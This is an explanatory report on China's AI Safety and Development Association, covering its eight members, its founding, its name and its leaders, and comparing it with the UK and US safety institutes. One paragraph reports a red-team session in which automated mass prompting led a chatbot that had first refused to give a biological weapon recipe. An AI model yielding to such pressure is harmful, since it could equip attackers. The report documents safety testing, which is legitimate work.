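# The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA): members, work and influence

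## What is CnAISDA, and what is an AI safety institute?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and government research bodies. It represents China in dealings with the AI safety institutes of other countries, the government-backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its members launched it in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. The founding members are:

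- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab)
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA)
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

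The organisers presented the association from the start as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar who chaired the Paris event, introduced it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an early analysis from a Stanford University project, traced the label to the summit's official list of side events, which used it before the launch. The association has since claimed a wider role. In July 2026 its organisers still spoke of "representing China", but they also promised research on how to evaluate the most advanced models and work on safety standards, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International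 Governance in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

### What an AI safety institute does

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten jurisdictions had one by the time of the Paris summit, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study of CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The researchers use the term broadly to mean any government-backed organisation with a responsibility for reducing AI risks.

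AI safety institutes differ considerably in the risks they focus on. Some work mainly on harms that already occur, such as privacy violations, biased systems or AI-generated images of child abuse. Others concentrate on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of society-wide harm. For example, an AI system could help an attacker shut down critical infrastructure. Another example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. People usually link catastrophic risks to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

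The institutes do roughly four kinds of work: they test models, research risks and safeguards, work on technical standards, and keep in contact with foreign counterparts. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, does all four and is one of the largest of its kind.

The institute's testing has no close parallel elsewhere in government. Some tests probe a model's safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, but it eventually produced a recipe after the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to repair the weakness and reports back. Other tests measure what an attacker could do with a model. One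 is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

This work requires money and staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their developers release them, shares some of its evaluation software for free, and is distributing more than £15 million in research grants. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

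The British institute is not a regulator and has no legal power over AI companies. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the companies train their top models, though the institute says it has "privileged access" to some developers' methods. It informs ministers, and its influence depends on how far they act on what they learn from it.

The American body is smaller and less settled. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes how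 the order was received.

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, help industry write voluntary standards, and assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. It also represents US interests abroad, with the stated aim of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Representing one's country is therefore a normal part of an institute's work, but CnAISDA is unusual in doing little else under its own name.

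The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The $10 million figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, which calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year by counting part of a government technology loan, and estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information.

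### A new agency or a network

The British and American governments each created a new unit with its own budget. Canada instead spread the task over several existing organisations, as did France and India in January 2025. Singer and colleagues group CnAISDA with these networks.

| Country | Body | Announced | Model | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | New agency | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff |
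| United States | CAISSI | November 2023 | New agency | $10 million a year, voluntary testing agreements |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Network of existing bodies | Earliest of the networks |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | Network of existing bodies | No mention of loss of control at its announcement |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Network of existing bodies | No mention of loss of control at its announcement |
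| China | CnAISDA | February 2025 | Network of existing bodies | Catastrophic risk in its founding document; no staff or budget of its own in 2025 |

The network model was practical for China because institutions in both Beijing and Shanghai had put themselves forward for the role. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing among them and left it free to decide later who should oversee frontier AI, if anyone. Members keep their separate identities and continue their own work. Three of them, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, already evaluate AI models, so China has some capacity for testing even though the association does not test models itself.

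In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or separate budget at the association. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, which suits a body that deals with foreigners better than one that supervises Chinese companies. The three researchers repeated most of these points in AI Frontiers after the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Their article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, published in the Geopolitechs newsletter around the time of the launch, had already judged a role like that of the British and American institutes unlikely in the short term.

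Whether CnAISDA counts as an AI safety institute depends on the definition. It does under the broad one, and The New York Times lists China among the countries that have formed bodies similar to the British one. It fits a definition by function less well, because in its first year the association itself mainly did one of the four jobs, contact with foreign counterparts, and left the testing and research to its members. Its subject matter, however, is closer to that of the original British and American institutes than to that of the newer networks. Its founding document proposes early-warning thresholds for dangerous systems, and the dangers it covers include catastrophe and threats to human existence. France and India did not mention loss of control when they announced their own bodies.

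### The name

The association's English name is a loose translation of its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which DigiChina renders as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, replaces "network" with "association" and omits "research".

Singer and colleagues suspect the word order is deliberate, so that foreign readers see a body concerned above all with safety, while Chinese readers see development first, as usual. That fits official policy in China, where the 2023 regulation on generative AI gives equal weight to development and security, and where economic growth has been the more urgent aim. But the English word order may not have been deliberate, because the association's own circle has used the English names loosely. The Tsinghua report on the Paris launch has "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and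 "China AI Safety and Development Association" in its last paragraph. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who publicised the launch, wrote "Network" in a newspaper article that week. DigiChina also found an older website, first captured by the Internet Archive in September 2024, with the same Chinese name and the English name "China AI Development and Safety Network".

Singer and colleagues suggest that the Chinese side changed "network" to "association" in the English name simply to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which a group of governments had formed without China in November 2024. The Chinese noun, *wangluo* (网络), has never changed.

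The most confusing word in the association's name is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended behaviour, while security usually concerns attackers and threats to the state. The same two characters appear in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. They also appear in one of President Xi Jinping's central political messages, the balance between development and security, so the association's name may have a much broader meaning for a Chinese official than for a British researcher.

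A Chinese "*anquan* evaluation" of a chatbot may check whether it helps users make chemical weapons, a test that would be familiar to testers in London. Or it may check whether the chatbot produces politically sensitive content, which is the main concern of the evaluations that the 2023 regulation requires. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the international AI safety community had taken its present shape. So when a Chinese institution reports work on AI safety, you cannot tell from the word alone whether the work concerns catastrophic risk.

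The British government has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, a change that would not show in Chinese because *anquan* means both. The US government dropped "Safety" from its institute's name altogether, so the word remains in CnAISDA's English name but no longer appears in the names of the two institutes that set the pattern.

### Leverage or external representation

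Observers disagree more about CnAISDA's purpose than about what it is. Its possible roles include external representation and leverage. External representation means speaking for China to foreign governments, institutes and experts, for example on a conference panel or in a joint statement with foreign scientists. Leverage means the ability to change what the Chinese state decides, not just having an audience or a public profile. Evidence of leverage would be a decision the government would not have made without the experts' advice, such as requiring companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release or funding research on loss of control.

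These experts are academic internationalists, Chinese scholars who work closely with foreign counterparts and favour shared international rules for severe AI risks. They include Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. These scholars have good reason to want both things from the association, but the government's interest is less certain. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backs the association more to take part in global discussions than out of alarm about AI. They note that the present design lets China do so without placing binding safety requirements on its own developers. But they expect any effect the association has within China to come through the standing it gives its members and experts.

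Representing China abroad could give a small circle of scholars more influence at home, because officials who rely on them to talk to London or Singapore have reason to consult them on domestic rules. It could also take the place of that influence, if a respected delegation abroad eases the pressure for regulation at home.

Neither CnAISDA nor the British institute can issue orders. But the British institute has its own testers, early access to unreleased models and a place inside a ministry, so its findings have a direct route to decision-makers. In 2025 CnAISDA had none of these, so any leverage it gained had to come through its members and their existing ties to the Chinese state.

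## How did Chinese experts come to found it?

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and CnAISDA launched fifteen months later. Singer and colleagues reconstructed that period from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They credit its founding to a small group of "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside a political system until officials are ready to adopt it. In their account, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a professor at CASIA, saw the new institutes abroad, wanted one for China and found a form that suited Chinese politics.

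But the government also wanted an institute, because without one it risked losing a place in international talks on AI safety. The order of events helps show how much each side contributed.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Regulators had more immediate concerns, and between 2021 and 2023 they issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, mainly to keep control of online content.

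In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed it, along with more than 100 scientists and other prominent people from around the world. Zeng signed both the statement and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements by MIRI, an American research institute. In July 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that AI might one day replace humankind.

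In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese and Western scientists there asked governments to register powerful models and require outside safety audits, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported. Signing such texts was easy and committed nobody in government to anything, but it put several of China's best-known scientists on record in favour of official oversight before the British and American institutes existed.

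In October 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry also published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out how China thought the world should manage AI. Days later the British government hosted the Bletchley summit, to which it had invited China despite fierce opposition. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union and others, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also promised to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety.

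The summit gave Chinese scholars a model to copy and a role in international work. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead an international report on AI safety. Zeng joined the report's advisory panel, Zhang became a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, joined the writing team.

### Calls for an institute, and the Third Plenum

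China's government did not immediately follow the British and American example. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the countries that agreed there to build a network of AI safety institutes. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of interest in a Chinese institute to the June 2024 annual conference of BAAI, one of the most prestigious AI events in China. During a panel on AI safety, several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk. The following month, Yao and Zhang publicly urged China to set up an institute and join the growing international network, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article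 by Elmgren and Guest.

The Party's Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 for its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually deals with economic reform. Its decision, which the government published in full on 21 July, set out reforms in almost every field, including AI safety. Singer and colleagues translate the AI safety goal as "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), translates it as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The decision did not mention an institute.

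How much this meant for frontier AI is open to dispute. The goal appears in a passage on public safety, alongside threats such as pandemics, natural disasters and cyberattacks, which suggests that the leadership had large-scale harm in mind. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, took it as a call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the control of general-purpose models. Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China* that Xi Jinping co-edited the official study materials on the decision.

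But the official explanation of the goal mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, discussed the decision in an interview that August. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and his examples of misuse were leaks of personal information, fake content and breaches of intellectual property. Concordia AI later called the plenum's wording vague in *AI Safety in China #20*.

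The decision still allowed supporters of a Chinese institute to present their proposal as a way to carry out Party policy, whichever risks the drafters had in mind.

### The rival bids

Several groups had already begun to position themselves. On 19 June 2024, before the plenum, Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network on X and called it "complementary" to the foreign institutes. Its website was only in English and mostly linked to work its listed members had already published.

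Shanghai followed in early July, unveiling the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory at the close of the World AI Conference. Shanghai AI Lab's governance centre founded it with a local body that tests and certifies information security, and the city's economic and internet authorities supported it. The laboratory planned to study safety standards, build technical tools for governance and help the AI industry grow. A review of the year in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found no news of activity there after the launch.

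Beijing followed on 3 September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng became its director, and Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI research institute, became his deputy. The institute planned a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI, as well as its own "Safe AI Foundation Model". It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", AISI being the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute. In October it hosted a meeting with the British AISI. Elmgren and Guest thought the Beijing and Shanghai bodies were "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level".

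A fourth name appeared in September 2024, when Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations and showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He presented the network as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The older website that DigiChina found dates from the same month and carries the same Chinese name, but it lists no people or organisations, so it is unclear who built it. The slide and the website show that the name was in use about five months before the Paris launch.

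Zeng was therefore involved in at least two of the bids and promoted the name that eventually won. He made his reasons public in a 19 September article, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024), which he signed as director of the Beijing institute. In it, he called for countries to study potential catastrophic and existential risks together.

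### Who could have been chosen

In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest published *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions already doing similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They read English-language reports on Chinese AI governance and searched systematically in Chinese, with some searches restricted to government websites. To qualify, an institution had to have close links to the state and work on at least one of three things: technical research and testing, standards, or cooperation. They also described some newcomers that had done little by then.

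| Candidate | Main strength | Main drawback as a national institute | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Testing; active in all three areas | Works on many technologies besides AI | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Testing and research; active in all three areas | Safety not its stated focus | Yes |
| BAAI | Bringing Chinese and foreign experts together | Mainly an AI research and development lab | Yes |
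| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | International dialogue | Policy research, not technical work | Through Tsinghua |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Safety standards | Broad remit, no testing or diplomatic role | No |
| Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed lab | Technical research | Close links to the military | No |
| CAC | Can keep AI services off the market | Central role in censorship | No |
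| Beijing and Shanghai safety bodies | City government backing | New, with little to show | Not by name |
| Chinese AI Safety Network | Zeng's international contacts | No close government tie | No |

The survey recommended the first five to foreign institutes as partners, and four of those five ended up in CnAISDA, directly or through Tsinghua. The CAC, which could block a dangerous model, and TC260, which wrote the standards, had the most formal authority, but neither joined. Foreign governments would have found the CAC an awkward partner because of its role in censorship. The association's members were easier for those governments to talk to, but none could decide whether a model reached the public.

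Three organisations in the table were active in all three areas, and each had a different sponsor. CAICT belonged to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. BAAI received money from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Shanghai AI Lab was a state-backed laboratory in a city that competed with Beijing. Choosing one of them as the national institute would also have meant favouring a ministry or a city.

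Elmgren and Guest saw other reasons for the delay. Chinese leaders wanted to lead in AI governance and might be reluctant to copy an institution that Britain and the United States had invented. They also risked a public refusal if they set up an institute and applied to join the international network. China was absent from the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, although some individual Chinese experts joined parts of it. Elmgren and Guest already thought that the government might "stitch together a consortium" from existing institutions, and they named Yao as a natural choice to lead any Chinese institute.

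### The launch in Paris

By early 2025 the government was paying more attention to international talks on AI. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a common term for a likely but neglected danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk. In February Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit as Xi's special representative, outranking the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley.

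The association launched on 11 February at a one-day side event. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event in the association's name. More than 60 experts took part, over 150 people registered on site, and the organisers counted more than 140,000 viewers online. The guests included researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and staff from the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of Western AI developers. The organisers described the theme as progress in AI technology and its applications. Singer and colleagues instead give the event a title about cooperation on AI safety and inclusive development, which matches the heading of a text the association presented there.

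Xue, who was chairing, described the association as a way to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Yao then spoke about the speed of recent progress, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost models, and about the risks that came with it. He said that Chinese safety research was booming and that scientists around the world had reached a consensus that governments could build on.

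Most of the other Chinese speakers dealt with law, industry and applications:

- Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, explained how future AI legislation might define AI, classify its risks and compensate people whom it harms.
- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five levels on the way to AI that thinks like a human, from basic language models up to consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and the third. He also called for safety strategies at the level of the model, the individual and the nation.
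- Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, spoke about uses of AI in farming, business and medicine.
- Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, listed China's standards and its industry's voluntary safety commitments.

In the organisers' report, the two foreign speakers spoke most explicitly about loss of control. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said that preventing it depended more on the few countries with the most advanced technology than on the United Nations. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be essential. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to pass strict safety tests before release, as medicines and nuclear plants must.

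In the discussion, Yao proposed sending students from developing countries to study in more advanced ones. Shen said that security should create good conditions for innovation and not be an excuse to sacrifice development, a view close to the official Chinese position.

Fu Ying presented the association at another event in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. She urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended China's open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Bengio's warnings. She argued that these models might be easier to misuse, but that their openness made problems easier to find.

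Fu and the organisers said the association had the government's support. State media covered the launch widely, but Concordia AI, reviewing events up to March 2025, noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

### Did experts or the state take the lead?

Judging by the dates, the scholars have a strong claim to the idea of an institute. They signed international warnings in 2023, called for an institute in June and July 2024, and used its eventual name that September. Sheehan saw the same order in China more broadly, with concern about AI safety growing first among elite scientists and then gaining some ground in top policy circles.

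The scholars' calls in June and July probably did not produce the plenum's wording, though, because the Party takes longer than a few weeks to draft a plan for years of reform. If scientists influenced the wording, they did so earlier and in private, and nothing in the public record shows whether they did.

The timing of the launch fits the government's interests better. For most of 2024 the government had several willing candidates and chose none. It launched the association less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, at a summit where a vice premier spoke for Xi. Officials could present the association as part of a foreign policy initiative that was more than a year old. The wish to be represented abroad does not explain everything, because China had stayed out of the Seoul agreement that led to the network, and the network formed before China had an institute to send.

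The scholars' involvement helps explain the association's subject matter. Its founding text covered catastrophic and existential risks, which Yao and Zeng had been warning about since 2023. A government that only wanted a delegate could have left out loss of control, as France and India had done weeks earlier. Most likely, the scholars supplied the idea, the name and the concern with catastrophe, while the government decided when the association could appear and how little power it would have.

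The scholars had ties to the government. Fu had been a vice minister, and Xue and Zeng both served on official advisory committees. They could promote a foreign idea partly because officials already trusted them to represent China.

### How a network settled the rivalry

Because CnAISDA was a network, nearly every contender got a place in it. It included the institutions behind the Beijing and Shanghai safety bodies, though not the bodies themselves by name. Shanghai AI Lab had co-founded the Shanghai body. The Beijing institute had drawn research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, CAICT and Tsinghua, according to Beijing Normal University, which also supplied one. The first four were all represented in CnAISDA, and Zeng belonged to it through CASIA. Yao had ties to both cities, since he taught at Tsinghua in Beijing and led the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

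By then, France, India and Canada had made the network model somewhat respectable, so China could announce a network without seeming to offer less than other countries. It also did not have to create a new agency or move staff and money between ministries.

The drawback was that nobody clearly ran the association, which had no director or secretariat at its launch. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the Paris side events, described this as a sign that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. Singer and colleagues described the arrangement more favourably, as giving the government flexibility.

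## Who belongs to it, and how are the members tied to the state?

Nobody is clearly in charge of CnAISDA, so its standing depends on its eight members and the people who speak for them. The state owns, supervises or mainly funds each of the eight, but none is a government office that can issue orders. Singer and colleagues sort them into universities, government-backed research centres, and research groups inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

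| Member | Kind of body | Authority above or behind it | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Public university | Ministry of Education | Best-known experts, foreign contacts, organisation |
| Peking University | Public university | Ministry of Education | Technical safety research |
| CASIA | State research institute | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi and his work with the UN |
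| CAICT | Ministry think tank | MIIT | Model testing, links to companies |
| CCID | Ministry think tank and service provider | MIIT | Unclear |
| BAAI | Nonprofit laboratory | Beijing city government, Ministry of Science and Technology | Model development, conferences |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Shanghai city government | Model testing, safety research |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Shanghai city government | Andrew Yao, help with events |

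The two universities, CASIA, CAICT and CCID are public institutions (*shiye danwei*) under Chinese law, which the state sets up to teach, do research or provide services. The central government provides much of the funding for the universities and CASIA. CAICT and CCID work for their ministry and also sell services to companies. BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute belong to a newer category that officials call "new-type research institutions". They depend on government money but have more freedom over hiring and pay, which helps them compete with technology companies for researchers.

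### What each member brings

Tsinghua University contributes the most to CnAISDA. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance recommends policies for China, studies how other countries govern AI, and organises an international forum for Chinese and foreign experts. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao directs, handles technical work. A third Tsinghua unit, Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy, has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks.

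Peking University has a Center for AI Safety and Governance within its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The centre's executive director, Yang Yaodong, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists him among the leaders of a separate safety programme. The conference, an organisation based in Beijing, also chose Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab, so members of the association also cooperate on safety outside it.

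CASIA is one of many institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main scientific research organisation. Its most visible contribution to CnAISDA is Zeng, who researches brain-inspired AI as well as AI ethics and safety.

CAICT has the closest contact with Chinese companies. It runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group under MIIT's guidance, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which summarizes Elmgren and Guest's 2024 survey, judged that this role probably gives CAICT a lot of influence over the industry. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and the alliance helps persuade companies to take part, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

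BAAI develops advanced models itself, but its main contribution to safety has probably been bringing people together. Its annual conference has included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Two of its senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have voiced concern about extreme risks. BAAI has been on a US trade blacklist since March 2025, which makes it awkward for Americans to work with.

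Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support China's AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. It is also one of the members with the most experience testing models for catastrophic risks. Yao's smaller Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is the city's second member.

### Why is CCID a member?

CCID, an industrial development body, is the member that most surprised Singer and colleagues. It has taken part in unofficial international talks on the digital economy but has played only a minor role in international discussions of AI policy. Most of its work has little to do with AI. It provides research and technical services to the government and helps run industry associations, describing itself as the lead coordinator of more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also offers the military industry testing services and help with turning joint military and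 civilian innovations into products.

Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might help coordinate and support the association, as it seems to do for industry associations. Or it might represent the interests of AI development, to balance members who worry more about safety.

The association's later activity gives little support to the idea that CCID runs its office. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported that three Tsinghua units and an outside think tank co-hosted the association's July 2026 event in Shanghai. CCID was not among the hosts. It has mostly appeared as a participant. Its head, Zhang Li, spoke at the association's session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. CCID also presented a set of voluntary company commitments there with CAICT, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, according to CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*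 (2025).

A balancing role is more plausible, though nobody in the association has confirmed it. CCID's membership also gives MIIT two of the eight places, more than any other industrial or technology ministry. MIIT both promotes and helps regulate China's AI industry, so it has reason to want a say in what the association tells foreigners about Chinese companies.

### Who is missing

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and its Shanghai counterpart are not members in their own right. Singer and colleagues say the Beijing institute appears to evaluate the safety of Chinese models, work that resembles that of a foreign AI safety institute. Rivalry between the two cities may be part of the reason the association left it out.

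No private company belongs to CnAISDA, which suits a body that presents itself as a counterpart to government institutes. But two of its members, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, build models themselves, so it is not fully separate from AI developers. Both also joined the AI security committee that the China Cyberspace Security Association set up in October 2023, which does include companies. That committee has 58 founding organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the National Internet Emergency Response Center, according to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*.

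The state's security organisations are also not members of the association. They sit instead on a group that first met in March 2026 under the standards committee TC260. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Wei as one of four vice-chairs, and the other three come from the national internet emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Some of the association's experts therefore work in China with the security organisations, which do not take part in the association's contacts with foreign institutes.

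### The leading people

In AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest name seven people as the association's leaders: Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhou, Wei and Xu Wei, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. Four of the seven work at Tsinghua, and none comes from Peking University, BAAI or CCID. The association has not said which of them is in charge. DigiChina found that its website listed ten "experts" just before the launch but gave them no specific roles.

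Andrew Yao owes his standing to science and teaching. Besides his two institutes, he leads Tsinghua's College of AI, which opened in 2024. Students from his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, have gone on to leading Chinese AI start-ups and laboratories. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise, a rare honour for a scientist. Yao speaks bluntly about AI in China as well as abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

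Xue Lan had the closest advisory ties to government. He chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He is also dean of the Schwarzman Scholars programme, a master's course at Tsinghua that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. That year he and Yao also co-wrote, with others, an article in *Science* warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

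Fu Ying, a former vice minister, had the highest government rank of the seven and was one of the most senior women in the history of the Foreign Ministry. Her interest in AI predates the safety institutes. In 2019 she led the development of principles stating that AI should be safe and controllable. She has been the association's main public spokesperson, but Singer and colleagues could not find her name on its website, so her role may be informal.

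Before the launch, Zeng Yi served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI while also belonging to the national AI governance committee that Xue chaired and directing the Beijing safety institute. His UN work makes him as visible abroad as the Tsinghua group, and his position does not depend on Tsinghua.

The remaining three have technical or managerial jobs. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Lab and is its chief scientist. He is known for the "45-degree law", his proposal that safety should improve in proportion to AI capabilities. He first presented it in Shanghai in July 2024. Wei Kai heads CAICT's AI research institute, so he is the only one of the seven whose main employer is part of a ministry. Xu Wei is deputy director of Yao's institute at Tsinghua and works on safety benchmarks. He has a much lower public profile than the others.

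Even before the association existed, several of the seven could put a proposal in front of people with the power to license a model, fine a company or issue a regulation. None of these posts gave its holder any of those powers.

### How scholars advise the Party and the state

According to Singer and colleagues, academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Officials rely on academics for technical knowledge and an understanding of other countries, and academics often advise senior Party figures personally.

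Expert committees are the most visible form of this advice. A ministry appoints scholars to work out principles for a new technology, and can then publish or adapt the result. Xue's committee produced the 2021 ethical norms on human control of AI. Such texts can introduce an idea into official language years before it appears in any regulation, but they do not bind companies.

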